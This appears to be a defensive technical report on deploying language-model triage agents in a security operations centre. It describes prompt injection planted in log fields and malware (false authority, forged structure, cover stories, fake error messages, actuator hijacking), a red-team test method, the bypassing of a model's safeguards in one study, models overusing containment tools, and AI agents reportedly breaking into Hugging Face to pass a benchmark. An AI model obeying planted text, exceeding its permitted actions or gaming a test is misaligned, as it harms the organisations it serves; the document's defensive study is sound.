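| Delayed logs | Hold back records until 30 minutes after the alert | Checks how recent the logs are, then searches again later |
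| Renamed field | Change the name of the field that holds the source address | Looks up the current field names and repeats the search |
| Failed query | Make some searches time out or refuse permission | Tries again and records the failure separately from an empty result |
| Shortened result | Return only the first five of several hundred records | Notes the limit and narrows the search or counts the records |

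The last fault also occurred in the Oslo study, where each database query could return at most five records. For each fault, the company should count the attacks that the agent escalated when it had complete evidence but dismissed when evidence was missing. A rise in escalations is a less serious failure, but the analysts still need the capacity to handle them.

In SIABench, GPT-5 stopped some tasks with usage-policy violation errors, and Jajodia and colleagues had to bypass the model's safeguards to complete the tests. A SOC shouldn't depend on such a workaround. If the model refuses to examine malware or is unavailable, the program calling it should send the alert to an analyst.

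#### A change of model

Changing the model alone can change the results. With AIDA's instructions and tools unchanged, F1 scores on the 300-alert subset ranged from 0.098 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.952 for Qwen3.5 9B. Size didn't reliably predict the score, since a model with 120 billion parameters scored only 0.717. The company also can't always keep using a model that works. In the autumn of 2025, before the SIABench study appeared, providers withdrew two of the eleven models tested.

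The contract should require the vendor to give notice before changing the model, and the company should repeat the tests before accepting the new one. It should compare the two models' verdicts alert by alert. In AIDA, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5 9B made the same number of each kind of error but disagreed on two alerts. On a larger sample, a new model could have the same error totals as the old one, yet catch many attacks the old one missed and dismiss just as many that the old one caught. The company should run the same test when the model's instructions change, because that too can make the model dismiss or escalate more alerts.

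#### Evidence for every dismissal

Finally, the company should require each dismissal to have a record listing the searches, their results and the log entries that explain the activity. Ordinary software can check that these entries exist and that the relevant log sources were working at the time, and it should block any dismissal that fails. The model shouldn't do this check itself, because self-review often turned correct verdicts into wrong ones.

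In ALERT-BENCH, if software had escalated every alert for which the five methods found no records, their combined miss rate would have fallen from 54% to 35%, but analysts would have received another 18% of all alerts, most of them harmless. A better rule would first make the agent try a wider time window or a different identifier, and escalate only if those searches also returned nothing.

Software can confirm that a log entry exists but not that it explains the alert, so analysts should also review a random sample of the alerts the model dismissed. They need to check who could have written each entry, because an attacker may have planted it as a prompt injection.

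## Testing language models against hostile text in logs and files

An attacker can plant text in a log without breaking into any system, for instance by putting it in the User-Agent field of a web request. The SIEM stores the entry unaltered because it may be evidence. If a triage agent later retrieves it, the model receives the entry and the SOC's instructions as one sequence of tokens. Nothing in that sequence reliably separates the SOC's words from the attacker's, including any labels developers add, because the labels are also text.

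The SOC can't leave such fields out, because they often contain the attack. In an SQL injection, for example, the attacker puts database commands into a web request, and the text of the request may be the only sign of the attack. The same request can carry a sentence meant to make the model dismiss the request.

LevelBlue's *Scenario 3* describes a security consultant's attempt to log in to a Windows machine with instructions for a language model in the account and domain names. According to the documentation he found, account names were limited to 20 characters, but in an earlier check the log had kept all 240 characters he entered in the two fields. A model that summarised the failed log-in named a payroll workstation as the source of the attempt, gave a false network address and didn't mention the instructions. An analyst who relied on the summary would have investigated the wrong machine.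 Microsoft decided that the issue didn't need an immediate fix. The demonstration was a single run on an unnamed model, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works.

### The Watchtower experiments

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how often such text works. They generated 200 log entries for each task, of which 120 recorded attacks and 80 were harmless. Templates supplied the content, with fields modelled on CIC-IDS2017 and a similar dataset. The researchers then added hostile text to one attacker-controlled field, chosen at random, in every malicious entry. They used four classes of text:

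- Direct commands tell the model to disregard its instructions and call the event harmless.
- False claims of authority pretend that the SOC's own staff have approved the activity.
- Forged structure imitates the system's own markers and notes, so that the log entry seems to end and a verdict seems to follow.
- Disguised commands look like encoded data.

OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini had to classify each entry, summarise it or recommend a response, both without defences and with three different defences. The simplest defence used tags around each field and an instruction to treat the contents as untrusted data. The other two kept the tags and added either a keyword filter or a fixed set of permitted outputs. An attack succeeded if the model labelled a malicious entry benign, recommended no action, or wrote a summary that left out the attack or accepted the planted text.

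| Task and hostile text | No defence | Tags | Tags and filter | Tags and fixed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification: direct command | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Classification: false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classification: forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary: direct command | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Summary: false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary: forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
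| Recommendation: direct command | 9% | 4% | 8% | 1% |
| Recommendation: false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation: forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Disguised commands never worked, and direct commands, the best-known form of prompt injection, never changed a classification. Summaries were the easiest target because a summary can mislead without containing a false label. Most of the corrupted summaries omitted the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was needed. Searching the summaries for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of the corrupted ones.

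Averaged over all tasks and classes of text, attacks succeeded 26.6% of the time without defences, 17.3% with tags, 13.2% with the filter and 11.8% with fixed outputs. These averages include the disguised commands, which no attacker would keep using. An attacker who chose the best class for each task would succeed in 33% of classifications, 38% of summaries and 20% of recommendations against fixed outputs, and in 22%, 35% and 21% against the filter. Fixed outputs have the better average, but the filter does at least as well against such an attacker, within the margin of error.

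False authority worked more than twice as often with fixed outputs as with tags alone, which is also odd because both set-ups used the same tags. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that having only two labels to choose from pushed the model towards "benign". But elsewhere they list three permitted labels, so the cause remains unclear.

Another limit is that the researchers tested only gpt-4o-mini, which OpenAI released in 2024. They also added hostile text only to malicious entries and reported no false-positive rate, so a defence could have appeared to work by making the model flag more entries, including harmless ones. The 0% rows are a partial baseline, because they show that the model recognised the malicious entries when the planted text had no effect.

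Pandey and Bhujang built a simple simulator based on earlier research. It predicted that direct commands would suppress 92% of undefended classifications, but they suppressed none. Results from older models, including gpt-4o-mini, can be badly wrong for newer ones.

### Results on newer models

Some models released in 2026 resist planted text much better. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) gave eight models 32 cloud logs containing hostile text, with five runs on each. The models acted as debugging agents, finding and fixing software faults, so the results may not carry over to triage. Shah's software intercepted every command before it could run. Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command in 86.2% of runs and GPT-4o in 52.5%, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Shah told the models to report their findings without fixing anything, Llama still issued the command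 in 30% of runs, and no other model did so in more than 2%.

A model that never follows planted commands may still be misled by a false explanation. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding a cover story to malicious Windows programs. The story presented each program as part of a legitimate security product and did not change what the program did. Gemini 2.5 Pro had classified 35 of the original files as malicious, and it classified 30 of those as harmless once they contained the story. Direct commands changed none of the 35 verdicts to harmless. A SOC that tested its agent only with direct commands would therefore have missed this weakness.

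GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 never called any of these files harmless. But GPT-5.5 Pro rated 25 of them less severe than "malicious", usually "suspicious", and Opus 4.7 did so for 15. A SOC that first reviews files rated malicious might reach the others hours later, or never. These two figures are probably too high, because Choi and colleagues measured them against Gemini's verdicts on the original files. GPT-5.5 Pro and Opus 4.7 may have rated some of the files suspicious even without the story.

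The attack was weaker on Linux malware, whose behaviour fitted the story less well. Gemini judged 16 of 40 files harmless, while GPT-5.5 Pro downgraded one and Opus 4.7 downgraded three. Resistance to the attack therefore depends on the malware as well as the model, so a SOC should test models on the kinds of file it receives.

The abstract of *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, July 2026) reports that attacks on three production models succeeded 83.4% of the time on average and up to 88.2%. The benchmark has 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 are hostile. Splitting the hostile text across several entries, which would evade a filter that checks one entry at a time, worked in 76.4% of cases. With a combination of filtering, stricter instructions and output checks, 8.4% of attacks still succeeded. The abstract doesn't name the models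 or explain what counted as a success, so a SOC can't compare these rates with those for gpt-4o-mini or apply them to its own agent.

There is even less evidence from real SOC systems. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC*, a Salesforce poster at DEF CON 34, catalogues the attacker-controlled fields that survive storage in a production SIEM and tests whether text in them reaches and steers the agents. This is closer to what a SOC needs to know than any of the laboratory studies, but the abstract contains no measurements. A second poster, Wilson's *The Weight of Evidence* from Microsoft, describes a triage agent built to study four kinds of tampering with evidence.

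### Hostile text in real malware

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a malware program called Skynet, which someone uploaded anonymously to VirusTotal in June 2025. Its code included a command for any AI system reading it to report that it had found no malware. Check Point Research gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the command and continued the analysis. The program looked unfinished and may have been an experiment, since it printed the data it collected on the screen instead of sending it anywhere.

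SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) analyses a working attack tool, a Mac program that steals passwords and browser data and gives its operator remote control. SentinelLABS attributes the program with high confidence to a group of attackers aligned with North Korea. The file contains 38 fake system messages that report problems such as expired sessions, full disks and repeated failures. The messages appear to be meant to make an AI agent treat its own session as broken, so that it stops early or refuses to continue.

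SentinelLABS reports no test of these messages on a model, so nobody has shown publicly that they work. The static scanners on VirusTotal still didn't detect the file when SentinelLABS published its report, but those scanners don't read the messages as a language model would, so the result doesn't show whether the messages work. SentinelLABS also mentions two other cases, the Hades malware and the leaked Shai-Hulud code, but doesn't say whether the text in either one succeeded.

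These cases are too few to show how common the practice is, but they show that attackers may want something other than a "harmless" verdict. Stopping the agent with an error has a similar effect to getting the file dismissed if the software then closes the case or leaves it in a queue nobody reads. GPT-5 stopped some SIABench tasks because of its usage policy, without any attacker trying to cause this. The rule that a refusal or error sends the alert to an analyst therefore also defends against Gaslight's method.

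### What each defence can guarantee

Many defences lower the success rate of attacks that researchers have tried. A SOC also needs to know which protections still hold when an attacker finds text that fools the model.

Marking untrusted fields helps but does not guarantee a correct verdict, because the model can still act on text labelled as data. In the Watchtower experiments, tags cut suppression by false authority from 68% to 15%, but forged structure still corrupted 75% of summaries. When Choi and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro to treat everything in a file as attacker-controlled and to verify any claims it contained about itself, the share of malicious files the model judged harmless fell from 83% to 43%.

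A filter guarantees only that the exact patterns on its list do not reach the model. Shah ran three commercial or open-source filters on the 32 hostile logs. Microsoft's and ProtectAI's each caught one and Google's caught none, although all three recognised the same hostile text on its own. The ordinary log content around it seems to have hidden it. Removing a whole field guarantees that no text reaches the model through that field, but it also removes evidence. Removal is reasonable for a browser name that rarely matters, but unwise for the text of a web request.

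A weak filter is more useful if the SOC treats each match as a reason to escalate. Ordinary visitors seldom address a language model in their browser name, so such text suggests an attack. The software should group the matches by source and add them to one case, so an attacker can't use them to flood the analysts.

Fixed output formats limit the model's answer to permitted values. This prevents the model from passing planted sentences on to an analyst or another program, but it doesn't ensure that the model chooses the right value. The strongest evidence for fixed formats comes from *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, Nakajima's conference talk on agents that investigate compromised computers. Nakajima planted text telling the agent to report that it had found no threat, then ran four models 50 times with each of four prompts. The attack succeeded in 0% to 12% of runs with a detailed prompt that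 required a fixed format, and in 0% to 100% with looser prompts.

The format may have helped less than this suggests. The detailed prompt also gave the model clearer steps to follow, and the sample answer that the model had to imitate marked the computer as suspicious. A model that copied the sample would have resisted every attack but also raised a false alarm on every clean computer. Nakajima reports no runs on clean computers that could rule this out.

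Using separate models for reading and deciding can give a stronger guarantee. One model reads the raw log and fills in a short form, with fields such as the type of request (chosen from a list), the number of requests and whether the server returned data. Ordinary software rejects any other content, and a second model decides from the form alone. The attacker's sentences can't reach the second model, but they may still cause the first to choose the wrong entry. The form should not include entries such as "approved test", because that information has to come from the SOC's own records. The form also leaves out detail that may matter for a new kind of attack. None of the experiments above tested this arrangement. AIDA's separate roles don't provide the same protection, because they all work from a shared ledger of evidence.

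Provenance labels tell the analyst who wrote each piece of evidence. Software can assign them correctly from the field's name, without using the model. The labels are most useful when several records repeat a single claim. For example, a false browser name may appear in the web server's log, the firewall's log and the alert, even though all three copies come from the same author.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Binaries Talk Back*, tested language models that examine program files containing planted text. Several analysis tools extracted the same text, and the models cited the results as separate evidence for a false claim. A check that counted each record separately approved 23 of 40 false claims. A check that grouped records with the same origin approved none, and still accepted all 40 claims that had proper support. In a later test with three real analysis tools, false approvals fell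 from 32 of 32 to zero.

The grouping works only if the software has recorded where each piece of evidence came from and also controls the final report. In that later test, the model's free-text answer repeated the false claim in all 32 cases, even though the check had rejected it. Santos-Grueiro solved this by having ordinary software write the report using only claims that had passed the check. A SOC that shows analysts an unrestricted summary beside checked evidence would have the same problem.

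Rules enforced outside the model give the strongest guarantee. In another of Santos-Grueiro's experiments, planted text led GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 to propose an unsafe action in 35 of 40 cases, compared with none of 40 for clean versions of the same programs. Presenting the text strictly as data reduced this to 15 cases. Separate software, which decided what to allow without relying on the models' judgement, then refused all 15 unsafe actions and approved all 40 matching requests from the analyst.

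For triage, the equivalent is a rule that the model may add information to a severe alert but can't close it. No text in a log can then suppress that alert, provided the severity label comes from the detector or the importance of the machine, never from the model. The rule also takes up analysts' time. In the earlier capacity example, the team set aside 60 of its 216 daily reviews for severe alerts. If the detector raises about 10,000 alerts a day, the rule can protect only the top 0.6%. For the rest, the SOC has to rely on defences that only reduce the risk, so it needs to measure how much risk remains.

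### A test with matched clean and injected logs

Without harmless logs for comparison, researchers may blame planted text for errors the model would have made anyway. In Shah's study, Claude Opus 4.6 issued a dangerous command in 15.6% of runs on hostile logs, but also in 18% of runs on harmless logs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 19.4% of hostile runs and none of the 50 harmless ones, so the hostile logs probably did affect it, even though it never issued the planted command.

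The test should use several versions of each alert that differ only in the text of one field. The company can take the base alerts from its recorded attack simulations and from harmless alerts that analysts have already investigated.

| Version | Attack alert | Harmless alert |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Shows how often the agent misses the attack anyway | Shows how often it raises a false alarm anyway |
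| Neutral text of the same length | Shows whether extra text alone causes misses | Shows whether extra text alone causes false alarms |
| Hostile text | Argues for dismissal | Argues for escalation, or blames another machine |

The neutral version matters because a long or odd field may confuse the model regardless of its content. The hostile text in the last column represents attacks meant to waste analysts' time or mislead them, as in LevelBlue's demonstration.

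1. Write new hostile text for each class. It should cover direct commands, false authority, forged structure, false explanations and fake error messages. Well-known phrases are a poor test, because developers may have trained the model to reject them. The testers should keep the text inside the test system and mark it so that nobody later mistakes it for a real attack.
2. Send the text through the real pipeline. The tester makes a web request or a failed log-in and lets the sensors and the SIEM process it. Pasting the text straight into the prompt would hide the effect of fields that the SIEM shortens or drops.
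3. Record whether the text reached the model. In an experiment described in Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel*, a poisoned log caused no harm when the search software did not retrieve it. Such a result says nothing about the model's resistance, and a different search could retrieve the log next time.
4. Score more than the verdict. The company should count dismissals, lower severity ratings, missing evidence, refusals and errors. Software can compare the machine names and addresses in each summary with those in the log. If the agent has tools that change anything, any action it takes because of the text is a failure too, and SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* reports a demonstration of exactly that.
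5. Let the testers adapt. They should know the agent's instructions, the filter and the output format, and have several attempts to get past them. Where the agent is a product that criminals can buy, they can practise in the same way.
6. Report the result for each class of text and each task, with the worst one first.

Suppose, for example, that the company tests 60 attack alerts, and the agent dismisses 3 in the clean version, 4 with neutral text and 16 with hostile text. Comparing the last two versions alert by alert, the company finds that the agent dismissed 3 in both, 13 only with hostile text and 1 only with neutral text. The hostile text therefore led to 12 more dismissals than the neutral text, an increase of 20 percentage points.

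To check whether chance could explain this, the company looks only at the 14 alerts on which the two versions differ. If the hostile text had no effect, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 13 to 1 is

2 × (1 + 14) / 2^14 ≈ 0.002

so chance is an unlikely explanation. Choi and colleagues used the same method to test their stricter prompt. On 14 files, only the model without the prompt gave a "harmless" verdict, and on no file did only the model with it do so.

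If the hostile text had reached the model in only 30 of the 60 cases, the 13 changed verdicts would be 43% of those 30. The company needs both numbers because the 20 points describe the whole system as it works today, while the 43% indicates what could happen if a new search tool retrieved more of the hostile entries.

The company should treat a good result as cautiously as a perfect score against simulated attacks. Thirty rewordings of one false claim of authority, for example, test little more than one wording would. The company should also repeat each run several times, because an attacker who can send a thousand requests needs only one to work.

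Before the test, the company should decide what it will accept. It might require that the agent never close a severe alert, a rule that ordinary software can enforce and testers can check with a few deliberate attempts. For other alerts, it might accept a rise of up to two percentage points in the dismissal rate for the worst class of text. An agent that exceeds the limit can still collect evidence for analysts, provided that a person decides whether to dismiss each alert. The company should repeat the test whenever the model, its instructions or the log format changes, and add new classes of text as they appear in real malware.

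## Limiting automatic action and planning for tool failure

Even an agent that passes these tests will sometimes be wrong. An agent that can only dismiss or escalate alerts does harm mainly by overlooking attacks. Giving it the power to isolate computers, disable accounts and change firewall rules means it can also do harm when there is no attack. A company therefore has to decide which actions software may take by itself, and what staff will do when the software fails.

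### Ranking actions by the damage they could do

The damage from a mistaken response depends on how easily staff can reverse it, how many people and systems it reaches, and how important those systems are. A company might rank its actions like this:

| Action | Undoing a mistake | Reach | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect more logs from a machine | Nothing to undo | One machine | Software |
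| Isolate a workstation | Minutes | One employee | Software, within limits |
| Disable an ordinary account | Minutes | One employee | Software, within limits |
| Disable an administrator's account | Minutes, but programs that use it may fail | Possibly many systems | A person |
| Isolate a critical server | Hours, if other services fail with it | Much of the company | A person |
| Delete data or rebuild a machine | May be impossible | Varies | A person, after making a copy |

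The effect of a command depends on how many machines it applies to. Quarantining a file on one laptop affects one person, but quarantining every copy could stop a program from working across the company.

Addington's *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* describes Agent-Lock, software that checks an agent's actions against a similar ranking. The top tier contains the systems that everything else depends on, such as the servers that manage log-ins. Agent-Lock also puts any machine missing from the company's inventory in this tier, so an outdated inventory doesn't leave a new critical server unprotected. It is also designed to block actions that would cut the SOC off from its own telemetry. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) reports a simulation with a comparable division of work, in which software isolated endpoints and people supervised the response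 to critical incidents.

### When acting pays

Suppose an alert has a probability *p* of being a real attack. If it is real, acting avoids a loss *L*. If it isn't, acting causes a wrongful disruption that costs *D*. The expected gain from acting is

*p* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *D*

which is positive when

*p* > *D* / (*L* + *D*)

In an invented example with *L* at $200,000, the threshold is about 2.4% for a workstation (*D* = $5,000) and 71% for a critical server (*D* = $500,000). These figures use the same *L* for both machines, but if an intruder on the server could do $5 million of damage, its threshold would fall to 9%. A milder response also lowers the threshold. Blocking only the server's internet connections might cost $100,000, which gives a threshold of 33% with the original *L* if it stops the attack equally well.

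In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) use the same formula to decide which alerts to escalate. They weight a missed attack ten times as heavily as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 9%. They first calibrate the detector's scores so that, for example, about 30% of alerts with a score of 0.3 are real attacks. Without calibration, the scores aren't probabilities and the threshold is meaningless. Because of the base-rate effect, the calibration data also need a realistic share of attacks.

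In the earlier capacity example, a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.002% raised 9 real alerts and 207 false ones a day. Its precision was 4%, which is high enough under the rule to justify isolating a workstation after every alert. Each day, this would avoid $1.8 million in losses and cause about $1 million of disruption.

But this compares acting with doing nothing, and the alternative is usually to wait for an analyst. If an analyst would reach the alert within half an hour, acting at once prevents only the damage an intruder would do in that time, perhaps $20,000. The threshold rises to 20% if a wrongful isolation still costs $5,000, for instance because the employee loses unsaved work. If the analyst can reconnect the computer with one click and the interruption costs only $500, the threshold is 2.4% again. An easily reversible action can therefore be worth automating even when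 people review every alert.

### When the attacker chooses the target

The rule fails if an attacker can choose the target of a false alarm. Suppose 8 of the last 10 alerts of a certain kind on a critical server were real. Under the rule, 80% is high enough to justify isolating the server. An attacker who can't break into the server may still be able to forge the next alert, causing the company to disconnect it at a cost of $500,000. The 80% doesn't apply to that alert, because the attacker created it to get the server isolated. The attacker can also pick the busiest day of the month, when *D* is far above its average.

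Updating the probability afterwards creates a different problem, because two forged alerts would reduce the share of real ones to 8 in 12, or 67%, below the 71% threshold. The software would then stop isolating the server, and the attacker could begin the real intrusion.

The company therefore needs some limits that don't depend on *p*. One is a list of machines that software may never isolate. Another is a daily budget for isolations. If software may isolate no more than ten workstations a day, forged alarms can cost at most $50,000 a day. Agent-Lock also limits bursts by referring the decision to a person after more than three medium-risk actions within a minute. An attacker could use up the budget with decoys, so the SOC should page an analyst as soon as it runs out.

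### Actuator hijacking

An attacker forging an ordinary alert has to imitate an attack well enough to trigger a detector, but when a language model controls the response, a sentence in a log may be enough to trigger an action. Nguyen calls this actuator hijacking. The attacker does not need access to the SOC, only the ability to cause activity that a monitored computer records. Most research on injected text considers only wrong verdicts or summaries, whereas Nguyen studied what happens when the model can act on the text.

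Nguyen used a real detection-and-response system in which a language model read the logs and controlled a firewall. Without defences, 3 of 8 attack scenarios succeeded, including one in which the system blocked its own network gateway. None succeeded with the full defence, in which software extracts trusted fields from the log and labels them with their origin. Every detail of a privileged action, such as the address to block, must come from one of these fields rather than from the model's free-text reasoning.

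This was a small test of one model in one deployment, as Nguyen acknowledges. Even if the scenarios were independent, zero successes in eight attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 31% at 95% confidence. The defence also does not cover cases where a trusted field is accurate but misleading. If an intruder sends an attack through the company's own proxy server, the log correctly records the proxy as the source, and blocking the proxy would disconnect everyone who uses it.

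Checking the target of an action as well as the evidence for it helps to close this gap. In Agent-Lock, the model proposes an action in a fixed format, and ordinary software approves it, blocks it or refers it to a person. Addington tested this on 50 synthetic incidents, running each five times. In the 15 incidents that contained planted instructions or forged logs implicating internal machines, the rate of harmful actions was 22% for GPT-4 alone, 18% with the fixed format and 0% with all the checks. Agent-Lock also blocked 6% of valid responses.

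The ban on disrupting top-tier machines holds whatever the model reads, as long as the list of machines is correct. It also means that a log-in server stays connected until a person acts, even if an intruder has taken it over. The evidence for Agent-Lock's provenance check is less clear, because two results are hard to reconcile. Without that check, 8 of 10 planted instructions succeeded, which is more than half of the 15 cases, yet the agent with no protection at all did harm in only 22%.

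Shah also found it more effective to check an agent's commands than to filter the logs it read, because dangerous commands contain recognisable patterns.

### Fast containment or human approval

Automatic containment is most useful when an intruder moves fast or nobody is watching. At the US agency, it could have disconnected the first GeoServer after four days instead of three weeks, although the attackers might still have reached the second one from the internet.

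Attacks run by AI agents leave even less time to respond. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) counts 7,677 actions on Saturday 11 July, or about five a minute. The agent had full control of one machine by 19:53 that evening and gained administrator rights over several groups of servers at 22:43, so an analyst who took three hours to respond to the first step would have been too late to prevent the second.

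Models with response tools tend to use them too readily. In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) gave four models simulated incidents in which an attacker moved from a phishing e-mail towards data theft. The models could search logs and e-mails, isolate machines, block domains and reset accounts. Each model handled 40 incidents of up to 15 steps.

| Model | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with a wrong containment | Containments preceded by a check of trusted evidence |
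|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% |

When the models acted, they identified the real threat but often hit harmless targets too. They took roughly 0.43 wrong actions for every correct one, so about 70% of their actions were correct. Under the threshold rule, that is enough to isolate a workstation but just short of what the critical server requires. But every simulated incident contained a real attack, and on a live network, where most alerts are false, this share would probably be much lower.

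The models may have acted so readily partly because the instructions listed every containment tool with examples of its use. Newer models may act less readily. The incidents also contained planted text. When this text was tailored to the incident, the models used details from the text in a tool call in 15% to 25% of cases, although some of those calls may have been harmless searches.

A company can get some of the benefit of both automatic action and human review by automating a short isolation. Software disconnects a workstation from the network for 30 minutes and pages an analyst, who extends the isolation or ends it. If nobody answers, the software should page a second person before the time runs out. For a critical server, the software can prepare the isolation and wait for approval.

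### Whether analysts correct wrong advice

Approval is useful only if the reviewer notices mistakes. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested this with 167 professional analysts, who each classified a queue of 25 e-mails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group saw the verdicts and reasoning of Microsoft's triage agent, and a control group did not. The agent had made no errors on these e-mails, so Bono added one invented wrong verdict of each kind to each queue.

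| What the analysts did | Saw the agent's verdict | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Missed an attack that the agent wrongly called non-malicious | 46% | 17% |
| Cleared a harmless e-mail that the agent had also cleared | 86% | 65% |
| Condemned a harmless e-mail that the agent wrongly called malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Recognised an attack that the agent had also recognised | 88% | 82% |

Seeing the verdicts helped analysts recognise harmless e-mails but made them much more likely to repeat the agent's misses. Each queue held 19 correct "non-malicious" verdicts and one wrong one, so the average analyst who saw them raised about four fewer false alarms per queue and missed 0.29 more attacks. That is worthwhile only if a missed attack does less harm than about 14 false alarms.

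Bono concludes that analysts have little reason to review the "non-malicious" verdicts, since they mostly agree with the agent. The same figures could also be a reason to improve the review. Bono also finds that analysts did not accept "malicious" verdicts uncritically, because the differences in the last two rows are not statistically significant. But the 54% is a bad sign for automatic response whatever caused it, because more than half the reviewers would have approved an action against a harmless e-mail.

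Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. The trial also can't fully separate the effect of the verdicts from the order of the e-mails. The group that saw the verdicts received the supposedly malicious e-mails first, so the agent's invented misses came later in the queue, when analysts may have been tired or expecting harmless e-mails. A third group had the same order without the verdicts, but Bono leaves it out when comparing these errors.

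Automation bias is over-reliance on automated output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accurate expectations of a system's performance among the possible remedies. These were not enough here, since the analysts relied too heavily on the agent even though Bono had told them that about 95% of its "non-malicious" verdicts were correct. General knowledge of AI may help somewhat. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, found that people with the least experience of AI slightly distrusted it. Those with a little more followed it too readily, and this effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The experiment was not specific to security analysts.

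Longer explanations do not reliably prevent over-reliance either. *From Text to Trust* (2025) found that analysis written by a language model did not significantly change people's accuracy or their reliance on AI advice when they predicted incomes and reoffending. Earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) suggests that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. Asking people to decide before they see the recommendation also helps.

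An approval screen should therefore show the target, the services that depend on it, and the original log entries with a note of who could have written them. For the most disruptive actions, the analyst should record a verdict before seeing the agent's. This takes longer, so it suits a few decisions a day better than all 216 reviews in the capacity example. The company can test whether its reviews work by adding wrong recommendations, as Bono did, to a practice queue that isn't connected to any live system.

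### The defence of Hugging Face

The attackers at Hugging Face were OpenAI's models. According to Fortune (2026), they were looking for answers that would help them pass a benchmark test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits language-model triage with finding them. The triage separated real signals from the daily noise, and correlating those signals exposed the intrusion. The security team cut off the models' network access on 13 July, more than four days after the first recorded action.

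noze, summarising the company's later technical report, is less favourable to the detection system. Several tools had produced signals, but the alerts' severity did not rise as it should have, and the signals never formed a single picture while the attack was running. The two accounts are compatible if the triage system made the connection late, but neither gives the time at which it did.

The responders then tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. noze identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. The news site The Stack quotes Anthropic, which makes both, as saying it had deliberately set its filters to trigger on some requests that were probably harmless.

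Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model whose parameters anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. Agents using this model analysed more than 17,000 recorded events, which the company says took hours instead of days. They also helped decode data that the intruder had disguised. An ordinary log search had found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that the decoding revealed.

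Hugging Face adds that running the model in-house kept the attack data and stolen credentials inside the company. This can be true only of the work done with GLM-5.2, because the team had already sent some attack data to the commercial services. A company should decide before an incident which logs it is willing to send outside.

The busiest day of the attack was a Saturday, and Hugging Face later changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages a responder within minutes on any day. The intruder's caution limited the damage. An employee quoted by Fortune said the intruder had made every destructive cloud request in a test mode, which checks a command without carrying it out. An intruder that wanted to cause damage could have done much more that weekend.

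### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

Security software can also stop a company from operating without any attacker. On 19 July 2024, the EDR vendor CrowdStrike sent Windows computers a set of new detection rules. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the rules required 21 input values but the software on the computers supplied only 20. When the software looked for the missing value, it read past the end of the list. This crashed the whole computer because the software ran in the core of Windows.

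About 8.5 million Windows devices failed, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines, and many got stuck in a restart loop. TechTarget's news report *CrowdStrike* describes major disruption at hospitals and airlines. Recovery took days, with more than 97% of Windows computers back online on 24 July and about 99% on 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024).

CrowdStrike had tested the software, but all 12 automated test cases accepted any value in the 21st field, so the software never had to read it. Several earlier updates had worked for the same reason. The program that validated new rules also checked them as if 21 values would arrive. CrowdStrike then released the update without staging it. The company has since added release stages, with time between them to measure the effects, and given customers more control over when they receive new rules.

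People wrote these rules, which were separate from CrowdStrike's trained models, so the case is not evidence about the robustness of machine learning. It does show that a customer needs to control every kind of update, because staging new versions of a model would not have helped if detection rules could still reach every computer at once.

### Fallbacks that fail separately

A fallback is of little use if the same fault disables it. A company whose backup detection rules run inside its EDR software would lose both in a crash like CrowdStrike's. It should therefore keep a few rules in the SIEM or firewall that don't depend on the EDR software or a trained model. These can cover rare, serious events, such as a new administrator account or a server that stops sending logs. If they raise ten alerts a day, analysts can read every one even when the other tools have failed.

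Health checks with known test events reveal failures that produce no error message. Every 15 minutes, a script could deliberately fail to log in to a test account, and separate software could check that the expected alert arrives within five minutes. A complete failure would then go unnoticed for at most 20 minutes. Once a day, the test should include sending the alert to the phone of the analyst on duty. A triage agent should be tested with both a recorded attack that it should escalate and a harmless alert that it should dismiss, because an agent that escalated everything would pass a test that used only the attack. The SOC must not exempt the test account from its other detection rules, or an intruder who discovered the account could use it to hide.

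The second language model should run on the company's own machines or come from a different provider, and pass the same acceptance tests as the first. Those tests should include real attack logs, to check whether the model refuses to analyse them. A weaker model is acceptable if the SOC knows how many more attacks it misses. If both models refuse an alert or return an error, the alert goes to an analyst.

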